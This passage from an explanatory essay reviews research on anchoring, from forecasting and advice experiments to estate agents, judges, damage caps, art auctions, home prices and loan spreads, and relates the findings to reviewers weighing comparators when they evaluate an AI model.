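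Their results by type of anchor bear directly on relevance:

| Type of anchor | Studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly random | 23 | 0.205 | 0.136 to 0.272 |
| Fixed, with no explanation | 20 | 0.275 | 0.101 to 0.433 |
| Some relevance to the item | 10 | 0.415 | 0.328 to 0.495 |

Relevant anchors still had significantly larger effects than random ones after Li and colleagues controlled for other differences between the studies, such as whether participants were buying or selling. But a relevant anchor might be the price that another buyer paid, which is evidence of what something is worth, so part of the difference may be justified. A correlation also shows how closely valuations follow the anchor, not what share of the distance toward it they move. So neither meta-analysis shows how much of the movement goes beyond what the anchor's information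 justifies.

### Forecasts with a known best answer

Forecasting experiments can measure the excess, because the experimenter creates the data and can calculate the best forecast. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, showed 207 online participants a series of 40 numbers and had them forecast the next two. Participants then saw the next number and forecast again, for 40 rounds, and more accurate forecasts earned higher pay.

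Each new number equalled a fixed share of the previous one plus a random shock, and the long-run average was zero. The best forecast of the next number is therefore that share of the latest number. If the share is 0.6 and the latest number is 50, the best forecast is 30. The fixed share is the warranted weight, and Afrouzi and colleagues varied it between groups from 0, where the latest number says nothing about the next, to 1, where it is itself the best forecast. They then estimated how strongly participants' forecasts actually followed the latest number:

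| Warranted weight | Actual weight | Excess weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

With a warranted weight of 0.6 and a latest number of 50, the actual weight implies a forecast of about 42.5, which is 12.5 too high. Participants did pay attention to relevance, but not enough, since the actual weight rose by only 0.54 as the warranted weight rose from 0 to 1. This weak response might explain why only some experiments on relevance find a difference. It also means that people make the largest errors with the least informative numbers.

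A standard statistical method came close to the best forecasts using the same past numbers, so a lack of data doesn't explain the excess. Unfamiliarity with this kind of series doesn't explain it either. When Afrouzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 students of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, telling half of them what type of process generated the numbers made no discernible difference.

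Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, went further and gave students in Osaka the exact formula, including the warranted weight. The students had to answer questions about the formula correctly before starting, and it stayed on their screens throughout. In one group, past numbers were useless and the best forecast was always 75. When these students raised their forecast for the current period by one point, they raised their forecast for the following period by an average of 0.64 points. The correct figure was zero, and 29 of 30 students exceeded it. In a group where the correct figure was 0.6, the average was 0.76. Ignorance of the formula is unlikely to explain these errors. The figures describe the link between two of a student's own forecasts, so they are not directly comparable with the weights in the table.

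Nobody chose the latest number to sway participants in these experiments, and participants could also see the earlier numbers, so the cause may differ from that of ordinary anchoring. Afrouzi and colleagues propose that the latest number is already in mind, while using older information takes effort. Their evidence is that forecasts followed the latest number less closely when the researchers drew a red line at zero or made participants click on the number from ten rounds earlier. The same explanation could apply to a reviewer who has one comparator on the page and would have to look up the others.

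Another group of experiments adds an anchor to a forecasting task that people can solve correctly. Meub, Proeger and Bizer (2013), in *Anchoring*, collected more than 5,000 forecasts from 455 participants. Without payment for accuracy, 42% of forecasts were rational with no anchor and 15% with one. Payment reduced the average bias to a third of its size. Making the task more complex doubled the bias, and increasing the underlying risk quadrupled it. Participants received feedback but did not learn to avoid the error.

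Meub and Proeger (2016) report in *Can anchoring explain biased forecasts?* that payment reduced anchoring only in simple tasks. That could help explain why Li and colleagues found no clear effect of payment on valuations. Extra effort helps when people can work out the right answer, but they can't calculate what a box of chocolates is worth to them. The source of the number can also matter. In *Anchoring in social context* (2015), an anchor derived from other people produced more bias than a neutral one, and differences in how relevant the anchors seemed did not explain the extra bias.

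### Good advice that gets too little weight

Research on advice suggests the opposite. In a typical experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the two estimates that the person moves toward the adviser's. It is the same as the weight *w* used earlier, with the adviser's number in place of the anchor. Someone who starts at 10, hears 20 and ends at 14 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, use 0.5 as the benchmark, which follows from the precision rule when the two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

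*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, by Bailey and colleagues, covers 346 effect sizes and 17,296 participants. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) reports that the average weight of advice in the meta-analysis was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

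With one equally good adviser, giving the advice the average weight of 0.39 instead of 0.5 loses little accuracy if everyone does so. If each person's own estimate has an average squared error of 1, a weight of 0.5 reduces the error to 0.50 and a weight of 0.39 reduces it to 0.52. The loss may be larger if people use different weights. If 22% of people ignored the advice and the rest gave it a weight of 0.5, the average weight would still be 0.39, but the average squared error would be 0.61.

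The loss is also greater with several advisers. Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight advisers. With four independent and equally accurate advisers, the total weight should be 0.8, which would reduce the average squared error to 0.20. With a total weight of 0.39, the error is 0.41, about twice as high. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's.

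People may give advice too little weight and anchors too much because the experiments differ in what people do first. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) point out that someone in an advice experiment has already made an estimate, which can act as a second anchor. In a standard anchoring experiment, the only number available is the experimenter's. People might therefore rely too much on their starting point in both cases, whether it is their own estimate or someone else's number. The house cat study offers some support for this. The researchers presented the anchors as other participants' answers, much like advice, but did not ask for a first estimate, and the anchors had a large effect.

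The warranted weight also differs. A weight of 0.39 is too low for an adviser who is as accurate as the person being advised, but it would be correct for an adviser whose typical error was 25% larger. For the earlier AI model, it would be nearly twice the warranted weight of 0.2 and just below the break-even weight of 0.4. People who adjust their weights too little for quality will underuse good information and overuse poor information. That fits the narrow range from 32% to 48% for advisers and the forecasting results where the latest number deserved little weight. It doesn't explain why forecasters gave the latest number almost full weight when it deserved full weight, while people discount good advisers. The forecasters had no adviser to distrust and had not first committed to an estimate without the latest number.

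These explanations suggest that the same reviewer could make either mistake. A reviewer who forms a view from test results and then hears about an earlier model may give that model too little weight, while one who reads the developer's summary first may give it too much. Reviewers who reliably resist anchoring would be hard to find. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined 41 studies with 9,825 participants and found that a person's susceptibility on one anchoring question only weakly predicted their susceptibility on another, with an average correlation of about 0.13. Scores from advice experiments are much more consistent, but they measure how far someone trusts outside numbers over their own, so a low score could come from someone who ignores good evidence.

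## Experiments with estate agents and judges

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers answering questions outside their own experience. Estate agents and judges, by contrast, value houses and set sentences as part of their jobs. Under the precision rule, people with better estimates of their own should give a quoted number less weight, so it should shift professionals' estimates less than amateurs'.

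### A house tour with an altered listing price

Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested estate agents on real houses in Tucson, Arizona. Plous describes the study in detail in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Dozens of agents each had twenty minutes to tour one of two houses for sale, inside and out. The houses had been officially appraised at $74,900 and $135,000. The agents also received a ten-page packet containing everything an agent normally uses to value a home except the official appraisal, including a summary sheet for the house, listings for other homes on sale in the neighbourhood and information about recent sales nearby.

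Agents who toured the same house received the same packet, except for one number. Northcraft and Neale had altered the listing price. Some agents saw a price 11 to 12% below the appraised value, and others saw one 4% below, 4% above or 11 to 12% above. The agents then estimated the appraised value, suggested a price to advertise, named a reasonable price for a buyer to pay and stated the lowest offer they would accept as the seller. Their average answers for the more expensive house were:

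| Question | Listed at $119,900 | Listed at $129,900 | Listed at $139,900 | Listed at $149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 |
| Advertised price | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 |
| Reasonable purchase price | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 |
| Lowest acceptable offer | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 |

The average estimate of the appraised value rose by $14,550 between the lowest and highest listing prices, an anchoring index of 0.49. The indices for the other three questions were between 0.42 and 0.53, and the results for the cheaper house were similar. Chapman and Johnson (1999) report in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* that the appraisals of students who took part also rose with the listing price.

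When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for their three main considerations, only about one in ten mentioned the listing price. Plous suggests that some agents may have been reluctant to admit relying on it, but that many were probably unaware of its influence. A reviewer who sincerely denies having used a developer's comparator may therefore be wrong.

Most of the $14,550 difference came from the agents who saw the lowest price. Between listing prices of $129,900 and $149,900, the average appraisal rose by only $1,982, an index of 0.10. Even the agents who saw the highest price valued the house about $6,000 below its official appraisal. Perhaps agents discount high prices because they expect sellers to ask for too much, but see no reason to distrust low ones. If so, figures that seem to go against the speaker's interests may be the most persuasive. But Northcraft and Neale divided a few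 dozen agents among two houses and four prices, so each average comes from a small group and the pattern could be due to chance.

No seller had asked for any of these prices, but the agents believed they were real. The experiment therefore still shows how professionals respond to a number they believe to be true. A genuine listing price that looked the same should have affected them the same way.

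The experiment doesn't show that the agents were wrong to respond to the listing price. A genuine listing price may reflect things the seller knows and a visitor can't see in twenty minutes. Suppose an agent's own valuation after the tour and a genuine listing price, less the usual markup, each have a standard deviation of $10,000 around the market value. The listing price then warrants a weight of 0.5, and an index of 0.49 is almost exactly right. If listing prices are less reliable, with a standard deviation of $20,000, the warranted weight is 0.2 and more than half of the movement is excess. Chapman and Johnson say the listing price should be irrelevant to the appraised value, whereas Wilson and colleagues found its influence unsurprising. Settling that disagreement would require knowing how reliable both listing prices and agents' own valuations are.

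Two details count against the agents. They had data on recent sales from the same neighbourhood, which should have made their own valuations more precise and reduced the weight they should have given the listing price. And if they had deliberately used the listing price as evidence, more than one in ten would probably have mentioned it.

### Later experiments with property professionals

Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, again compared agents with students in a field experiment. The anchoring index was 67% for the agents and 86% for the students. The agents were also overconfident. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that the list price influenced the agents unconsciously, while the students knew they had no idea what the property was worth and deliberately started from the list price.

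If that is right, the students' larger movement toward the list price may have been more reasonable than the agents' smaller one. The students' weight of 0.86 is correct for someone whose own guess is about one-sixth as precise as the list price, which is plausible for a student with no experience. The agents' weight of 0.67 is correct for someone whose judgment is half as precise. If the agents were as good at valuing property as they believed, they should have moved much less.

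Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, surveyed 170 Polish valuers, brokers, property managers and academics. Five experts first valued a flat at an average of 217,000 złoty from a short written description. The participants then read the same description with one extra sentence giving a proposed price of either 139,000 or 295,000 złoty. Their valuations averaged 195,882 złoty with the lower price and 267,508 złoty with the higher one, which gives an anchoring index of 0.46. That is close to the result from Tucson, although the Polish participants had no tour or comparable sales and so had more reason to rely on the proposed price.

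Kazak and colleagues found no correlation between experience and accuracy, and conclude that expertise doesn't guarantee an unbiased valuation. But their test could easily have missed a benefit of experience. They counted overestimates as positive errors and underestimates as negative ones, and combined participants who saw the high price with those who saw the low one. If experienced professionals resisted both prices, their errors would have been smaller in both directions, and the two changes would have tended to cancel out in the correlation. Errors did vary most among participants with five years' experience or less.

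Other evidence suggests that property professionals rely on the easiest number available. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that negotiators familiar with property often neglected pricing information that was hard to interpret and based their expectations on the seller's asking price. Professionals may be better than amateurs at spotting a suspicious number, though. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, the more precise a price is, the more strongly it anchors amateurs, but a very precise price, such as €978,781.63 for a house, can backfire with experts.

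### Judges and sentencing demands

Englich and Mussweiler (2001) ran the sentencing experiment with the computer science student. The higher demand added almost 8 months to sentences, an index of about 0.35. Mussweiler and colleagues add that the judges averaged more than 15 years' experience and that the demand influenced inexperienced law students to a similar degree.

Judges in these experiments had plenty of other information. Englich (2006) explains in *Blind or Biased?* that legal experts helped prepare the case files, which contained witness statements, expert opinions and the relevant passages of the penal code. Experienced judges who read the same file on a rape case nevertheless reached decisions ranging from acquittal to a sentence of five and a half years. Since individual judgments vary so much, a judge might sensibly give some weight to a competent prosecutor's opinion, but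 that argument doesn't apply to a demand from a student with no legal training.

In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, junior lawyers set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case by throwing dice. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was either three or nine months on probation. Although 79% of the lawyers described the number as irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled the higher demand gave longer sentences. The dice, like the wheel of fortune, provided no information about the right answer, so the whole effect was an error.

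Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, used a similar shoplifting case to compare junior lawyers with students from other subjects. The prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the defence always asked for one month. Before sentencing, participants described a happy or sad event from their own lives. The index for the lawyers was 0.53 after a happy memory and 0.43 after a sad one. For the students it was 0.52 after a sad memory but only 0.04 after a happy one. The 163 participants were divided into eight groups, so the last result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The lawyers showed no sign of being more resistant than the students, but they felt more certain of their sentences (6.4 against 4.8 on a nine-point scale). Englich also reports that experienced judges were more confident than junior lawyers but equally biased.

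### Testing the objections

Many of these experiments were very small. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) lists the sample sizes of Englich and Mussweiler's three studies as 19, 44 and 16. The smallest was the study of judges with 15 years' experience. In that study and the one with 44 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the effect includes zero. But all three effects point in the same direction, and pooling them gives an interval that excludes zero. The evidence that anchors influence legal professionals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they change sentences by any exact number of months.

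Imhoff and Nickolaus raise two further objections in *Combined Anchoring* (2021). First, some of the anchors came from unlikely sources, such as a journalist who telephoned the judge or a spectator who shouted a sentence across the courtroom. Second, many of the experiments asked participants whether the demand was too high or too low before asking for a sentence, though no court requires a judge to answer that question. People may keep their sentence close to the demand partly to be consistent with their first answer, and in one earlier experiment the effect disappeared when participants were not asked to evaluate the demand.

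Imhoff and Nickolaus therefore ran a larger, preregistered experiment without the comparison question. They gave 475 law students a detailed file on a man who had killed another man with a blow from a bottle. The file contained police, medical and witness reports and closing speeches from both sides. The researchers varied the two sides' demands and which side spoke first. The average sentences, in months, were:

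| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Sentence when prosecution spoke first | Sentence when defence spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Sentences rose by about 14 months when the prosecution asked for 48 months more (an index of roughly 0.3), and fell by about 17 or 18 months when the defence asked for 48 months less (an index of 0.35 to 0.38). These results are close to Englich and Mussweiler's, so the comparison question and the tiny samples can't explain the whole effect.

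Opposing demands cancelled out on average but not in individual cases. In the first and last rows of the table, the midpoint between the two demands is 90 months and the average sentences are similar. But when the demands were far apart, the sentences varied more, with a standard deviation of about 30 months instead of 14 to 21. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that the two demands influenced different people. If both sides choose extreme numbers, the average defendant may be no worse off, but each defendant's sentence depends more on which judge hears the case.

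The order of the speeches made no difference. Englich had argued that letting the prosecution speak first disadvantages the defence, partly because defence lawyers move their recommendations toward the prosecutor's demand. Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment can't rule out this shift, because they fixed both demands in advance. They think experienced lawyers are unlikely to be swayed in this way, but Englich reports that the prosecution's demand influences defence lawyers without their noticing.

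The sentences in these experiments were hypothetical, and people may think harder when the consequences are real. Some researchers have made the trials more lifelike. *Time is Money* reports a video-based experiment with 732 people on damages for pain and suffering. Large lump-sum demands led to larger awards. When lawyers expressed demands of a similar size as an amount per unit of time, awards did not increase, though the demands did affect whether participants held the defendant liable. In the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues collected, recordings of mock trials produced effects at least about as large as written summaries did.

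Englich describes analyses of real case files in which judges' sentences closely followed prosecutors' requests. But prosecutors presumably ask for longer sentences when crimes are worse, so requests and sentences would rise together even if the requests had no influence.

### Guidelines and damage caps

Besides prosecutors' demands, which are neither true nor false, courts use accurate, official numbers such as sentencing guidelines, legal limits on damages and the amounts awarded in earlier cases.

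The law requires judges to consider sentencing guidelines, so a judge who moves toward one isn't making a mistake. Englich counts guidelines among the safeguards that should protect sentences from irrelevant influences, but that protection seems limited. Participants in experiments by her group and by Imhoff and Nickolaus had the relevant passages of the penal code in front of them, and other numbers still influenced their sentences. Bystranowski and colleagues also found substantial anchoring in studies that restricted answers to a fixed range. Everyone in such an experiment sees the same legal range, so the results don't show how much the range itself influences sentences.

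Damage caps provide a clearer test. A cap is the most a court may award for a particular kind of harm. It should reduce any award that would otherwise exceed it and leave smaller awards unchanged. Suppose a juror thinks $200,000 is fair and then learns that the law allows up to $1 million. The limit is accurate and legally relevant, but it is weak evidence of what this plaintiff deserves. If the juror then awards $300,000, the cap has raised an award it was not meant to affect.

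Englich cites work by Hinsz and Indahl in which limits on damages increased awards. Englich also cites a study by Robbennolt and Studebaker on punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff. High caps made these awards larger and more variable than having no cap. A legislature that introduces a cap to reduce payments may therefore increase some of them. Similarly, if an overseer publishes a maximum acceptable error rate, reviewers may become more comfortable with rates just below it, although nobody in these experiments judged error rates.

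### Showing jurors the awards in comparable cases

Jurors have very little guidance when they set damages for pain, and their awards vary enormously. Some judges and scholars want courts to tell jurors what other juries awarded in similar cases, as English courts routinely do. Critics object that those awards may also have been arbitrary, and that the guidance is only as good as the selection of cases. Under one proposal, the court would choose the final list from its own suggestions and those of the opposing parties, which would give each party a strategic reason to suggest cases that favored it.

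*The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* (Bavli and Mozer, 2019) tested how information about earlier awards affects damages, using about 5,500 online participants in one experiment and about 2,500 in a second. Participants read a short account of one of two cases. In one, a company had dumped waste in a river and caused a young woman's fatal cancer, and participants set damages for her pain and suffering. In the other, a car manufacturer had concealed an airbag defect that left a driver with brain damage, and participants set punitive damages. Some participants received no information about earlier awards. Others learned the average, the range or a list of five awards from similar cases, and the judge told them they were free to use or ignore these numbers.

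The researchers made up the earlier awards to create fair and biased selections. They treated the median awards from a pilot study, $2 million for pain and suffering and $1 million for punitive damages, as correct and centred the fair selections on them. The biased selections centred on $1 million and $100,000, as though a court had chosen its comparable cases very badly. In the second experiment, the biased selections were about three times too high.

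The guidance made awards less erratic. Bavli and Mozer measured error as the average squared distance from the correct award, which counts both scatter and any consistent shift. In the first experiment, every type of guidance reduced this error significantly, including the biased selections. In the second, guidance reduced it in every condition, though two of the reductions were not statistically significant. Guidance also narrowed the spread of the middle half of awards for punitive damages, but the spread widened in several comparisons for pain and suffering, probably because some participants saw earlier awards ranging from $200,000 to $15 million.

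Bavli and Mozer conclude that guidance can also shift the size of awards, but that any shift was small compared with the reduction in scatter, even when the selection was biased. They also describe an earlier experiment by Saks and colleagues (1997), in which well-matched past awards reduced scatter with little or no change in the size of awards. In that experiment, a cap performed poorly and sometimes made awards larger and more variable.

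The conclusion about biased selections is less reassuring than it sounds. Without guidance, the average squared error for punitive damages was 146 trillion, equivalent to a typical error of about $12 million, because a few participants made enormous awards. If every participant who saw the biased selection had copied its average of $100,000, each award would have been $900,000 too low, a squared error of 0.81 trillion. By this measure, accuracy would have improved by more than 99%, even though the selection would have determined every award and made it 90% too low. Bavli and Mozer also found improvements after limiting punitive awards to $5 million, so extreme awards aren't the only explanation. But unguided awards varied so much that guidance was almost certain to reduce the squared error.

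The right measure depends on who is affected. For someone with a single case, a predictable award that is somewhat too low may be better than an unpredictable one. A manufacturer facing many similar claims cares more about the average, because scatter tends to cancel out but a consistent shift doesn't. If scatter accounted for nearly all of the original error, the $900,000 shift would matter more than the scatter after about 180 cases. A company that could influence the choice of comparable cases would have a strong reason to do so, even if each award became more "accurate".

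Real juries might also respond differently. The participants earned 20 to 30 cents each, read a few paragraphs and decided alone. Jurors hear the evidence at length and discuss it with each other, and courts can reduce excessive awards. If that leaves fewer extreme awards, guidance would reduce variation less, and a biased selection of reference numbers would be more likely to do net harm.

### Experts, amateurs and relevance across the legal studies

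Bystranowski and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 29 studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. Some studies compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and others compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Group of results | Anchor compared with no anchor | High anchor compared with low anchor |
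|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchors | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Anchors from a party to the case | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant anchors | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Publication bias seems to have inflated the average effects by about a third to a half, but substantial effects remain after the correction. The professionals moved slightly less than the laypeople in both kinds of study, and neither difference was statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, it may be too small, because professionals have training and past cases to draw on and should give the reference number less weight. If they move almost as far as laypeople, more of their movement may be unwarranted.

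Relevance made no clear difference either. Bystranowski and colleagues classed an anchor as relevant if it was objectively informative or if the law required people to consider it. Caps and awards in similar cases counted as relevant. Compared with no anchor, relevant anchors had only a slightly larger effect than irrelevant ones, such as an award on a television court show. The figure of 0.65 in the last row comes from only two results. Glöckner and Englich's sentencing studies and Li and colleagues' meta-analysis of prices found larger effects for relevant anchors, so the legal studies may have been too few and too varied to show the difference.

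Numbers from a party to the case are the closest match to strategically chosen ones, because the party has an obvious interest in the outcome. People showed little sign of discounting them for that reason. In comparisons with no anchor, plaintiffs' demands had significantly larger effects than other anchors. Some of that influence may be reasonable, since a plaintiff who asks for more may have suffered more. But Bystranowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein (1996) in which larger demands led to larger awards without changing how severe participants thought the harm was. Those participants don't seem to have treated the demand as evidence about the injury.

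## Market records of past prices pulling new ones

The estate agents and judges in these experiments lost nothing if they were wrong, and researchers had made up many of the numbers they saw. Market records avoid both problems. The last sale price of a painting, or the interest rate on a company's last loan, is a true figure that people making the next deal usually know, and somebody loses money if they give it too much weight.

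An old price deserves some weight, since a painting that once sold for an unusually high price may be unusually good. Experimenters can isolate the influence a price has beyond that weight by showing different people different prices for the same house. A painting in a real market has only one price history, so economists need another method.

### Separating quality from the pull of an old price

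*Anchoring Effects* (Beggs and Graddy, 2009) studies auctions at Christie's and Sotheby's, using the art market's booms and slumps to test whether past prices influence new ones. If one of two equally good paintings last sold in a boom and the other in a slump, the first will have the higher past price. That difference is no guide to what either painting is worth today, so it should not affect the next sale.

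They first estimated how a painting's features, including its artist, size, medium and date, affect its price. Their records covered about 12,000 Impressionist and modern paintings auctioned in London and New York between 1980 and 1990, and about 3,400 contemporary works auctioned in London between 1982 and 1994. They also estimated the general level of art prices in each half-year. The features and the general price level together explained 75 to 83% of the variation in the logarithm of sale prices.

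The model gives two predictions for any painting that came up for auction twice, one for the market at the time of the old sale and one for the current market. Beggs and Graddy then used a regression to explain the new price:

new price = *m* × current prediction + *A* × (old price − current prediction) + *Q* × (old price − old prediction)

All prices are in logarithms, so the gaps are roughly percentage differences. The regression also allowed for the number of months between the two sales. *A* measures anchoring and *Q* measures quality that the model can't see, such as beauty. Three imaginary paintings, each with a current prediction of $100,000, show why both gaps are needed:

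| Painting | Old price | Old prediction | Old price compared with current prediction | Old price compared with old prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last sold in a boom | $110,000 | $110,000 | 10% above | Equal |
| Last sold in a slump | $90,000 | $90,000 | 10% below | Equal |
| Unusually beautiful | $110,000 | $100,000 | 10% above | 10% above |

The boom painting and the beautiful one both sold for $110,000 in the past. The boom painting's price was exactly what the model predicted from its features and the market, so it isn't evidence of unusual quality. The beautiful one sold for 10% more than the model predicted, which suggests that bidders saw something in it that the model didn't account for. If buyers use old prices only as evidence of quality, the beautiful painting will sell for more than $100,000 and the other two will sell for $100,000 each, so *Q* will be positive and *A* will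 be zero.

The last term therefore accounts for the legitimate information in the old price. The middle term should then have no weight, so any effect it still has is excess pull. The method works only if the market has moved between the two sales. Otherwise the two predictions are the same, so the two gaps are equal and the regression can't separate anchoring from quality.

### Results from art auctions

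Beggs and Graddy compared catalogue pictures to make sure that they had found the same painting twice, which left few resales. These were the estimates of *A*:

| Paintings | Resales | Estimate of *A* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionist, all sold | 76 | 0.708 | 0.131 |
| Impressionist, resold within 3½ years | 54 | 0.852 | 0.139 |
| Contemporary, all sold | 34 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| Contemporary, resold within 3½ years | 22 | 0.498 | 0.192 |

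For Impressionist art, an old price 10% above the current prediction was associated with a new price about 7% higher. In the example, the boom painting would sell for about $107,000 and the slump painting for about $93,000, although they are equally good. For contemporary art as a whole, the estimate is too close to zero to count as evidence of anchoring, though it is much larger for quick resales. Beggs and Graddy suggest that the extreme rise and fall in contemporary prices may have made old prices less obvious as anchors.

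The auction houses' experts, who publish a low and a high estimate for each work before the sale, showed a similar pattern. Their low estimates followed past prices with a coefficient of 0.679 for Impressionist art and 0.294 for contemporary art. But an expert who correctly expects bidders to anchor should produce the same estimates as one who anchors.

Bidders themselves seem to have responded to old prices, either directly or through the experts' estimates. Each seller sets a secret minimum price. If old prices had influenced only sellers, more of the paintings with high old prices would have gone unsold, because their minimums would have exceeded what bidders would pay. Beggs and Graddy found no effect on the chance of a sale, although they had so few paintings that they could have missed it.

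The samples also leave the size of the effect very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.96 for the Impressionist estimate and from about 0.12 to 0.87 for quick contemporary resales. Most of the Impressionist paintings came back to auction after the market had risen, so the result is stronger evidence that low old prices hold new prices down than that high ones push them up.

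The method also assumes that a painting's unseen quality stayed the same between sales. That is reasonable for its physical condition, since collectors look after valuable paintings and experts rarely expose one as a fake. Errors in the price index are more worrying. If several masterpieces happen to sell in one half-year, they can make the index too high. An ordinary painting resold in that half-year will then fetch less than its predicted price, and its old price will also tend to be below that prediction, so the error will look like anchoring in the regression. Beggs and Graddy acknowledge that their index picks up some unseen quality, but their Impressionist estimates barely changed when they used much cruder models to predict prices.

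In a further check suggested by a referee, Beggs and Graddy allowed each Impressionist artist's popularity to change from year to year and adjusted the old prices for movements in the art market. They found no significant anchoring effect. They cautiously suggest that people anchor on the price actually paid rather than its present-day equivalent. This is plausible, since the actual price is the one people remember and can look up. But they changed two things at once, so changing tastes could also explain part of the original result. Adjusting the prices also removes much of the market movement the method depends on, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

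Later studies of auctions support the general finding. In *Empirical evidence of anchoring and loss aversion from art auctions*, Graddy, Loewenstein and colleagues again found that anchoring matters more for paintings resold quickly. Moses, Hong and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem of unseen quality by studying the order of sales. Christie's and Sotheby's hold their big New York auctions in the same week, and a fixed rotation decides which goes first. When the first house happened to have the more expensive paintings, the week's sale premium was around 21% above its average, and the share of paintings sold was around 11% higher. A strong market is an unlikely explanation, because neither house chose its place in the rotation. The anchors were true prices of other paintings, and bidders had even less reason to rely on these than on a painting's own past price.

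### Asking prices in home sales

The effect appears far smaller in home sales. In *A Homeowner's Dilemma*, Bucchianeri and Minson (2013) analysed more than 14,000 sales, controlling for each home's features, location and date of sale. For the average home, overpricing by 10 to 20% was associated with a sale price only $117 to $163 higher.

The average home in the sample sold for about $233,000, judging by percentages that The Journalist's Resource's *A homeowner's dilemma* quotes from the study. Overpricing it by 10% adds about $23,000 to the asking price, so a gain of $163 is 0.7 cents per extra dollar, an anchoring index of 0.007. When estate agents valued a house in Tucson, the index was about 0.49, roughly 70 times as large. Homes listed at least 20% too high gained more, $373 to $513, but still only about a cent per extra dollar.

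These comparisons are rough because the two descriptions of the dollar figures differ. The study's abstract gives $117 to $163 as the gain from overpricing, but the passage quoted by The Journalist's Resource describes it as an additional gain "for each 10% increase in the expected price", which may not be the whole effect.

If the abstract's description is right, a homeowner has almost nothing to gain from a high asking price. A longer wait to sell could easily cost more than the $163 gain, and the analysis held the length of the wait constant. Estate agents disagree about how to set asking prices. Most professional advice favours a low one, in the hope of starting a bidding war, but the data from Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania between 2005 and 2009 did not support that strategy.

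Several differences could explain why the pull is so much weaker than in the Tucson experiment or the art market. An asking price comes from a seller who obviously wants more money, whereas an old auction price is a sum that somebody paid. Buyers can also visit similar homes nearby, while every painting is unique. Finally, an agent in an experiment can write down any valuation, but a sale price results from bargaining, so a seller who asks too much must find a buyer willing to pay it or reduce the price.

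Bucchianeri and Minson thought that sellers' motives or unseen differences in quality probably didn't produce their result. Even if they are right, the size of the effect matters more here than its existence, because strong anchoring in an experiment doesn't guarantee that an interested party can move a market price by a useful amount.

Sellers may find it harder than buyers to stop relying on old figures. Since March 2012, the UK Land Registry has published data on recent home sales every month. In *Learning From Past Prices*, Risteska used these releases to study how sellers respond to new information and found that they give old information too much weight when setting prices.

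### Old interest rates in new loans

Company loans offer larger samples than art auctions. A bank charges a company a credit spread, the interest above a benchmark rate that compensates the bank for the risk of not being repaid. Lenders usually express it in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The right spread depends on the company's prospects and current market conditions, so the spread on a loan from years ago should matter only if it reveals something about the company.

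Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues (2015), in *Anchoring on Credit Spreads*, studied more than 15,000 loans made between 1987 and 2008 to companies that had borrowed before. They first looked only at how market spreads had moved since each company's last loan, leaving out the company's own old spread. Among companies with the same credit rating, those that had last borrowed when market spreads were much higher paid about 11% more than the typical borrower, and those that had last borrowed when spreads were much lower paid about 11% less.

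They then applied Beggs and Graddy's equation to the 8,525 loans for which they had enough company data. The estimate of *A* was 0.22 for long-term credit lines and 0.16 for ordinary term loans, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.04. Suppose a company's finances and the current market imply a spread of 150 basis points on a credit line, but the company paid 200 last time. With a coefficient of 0.22, it will now pay about 160.

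Many companies borrowed again at exactly their old spread. Even when market spreads had moved by more than 25%, around one loan in ten had the same spread as the company's previous loan, and no other size of change was as common. If old spreads mattered only as a rough sign of a company's risk, new loans would not cluster at exactly the old figure.

Dougal and colleagues tested several other explanations by repeating the analysis on loans to which each explanation could not apply, or applied less well:

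| Rival explanation | Loans included in the test | Estimate of *A* |
|---|---|---|
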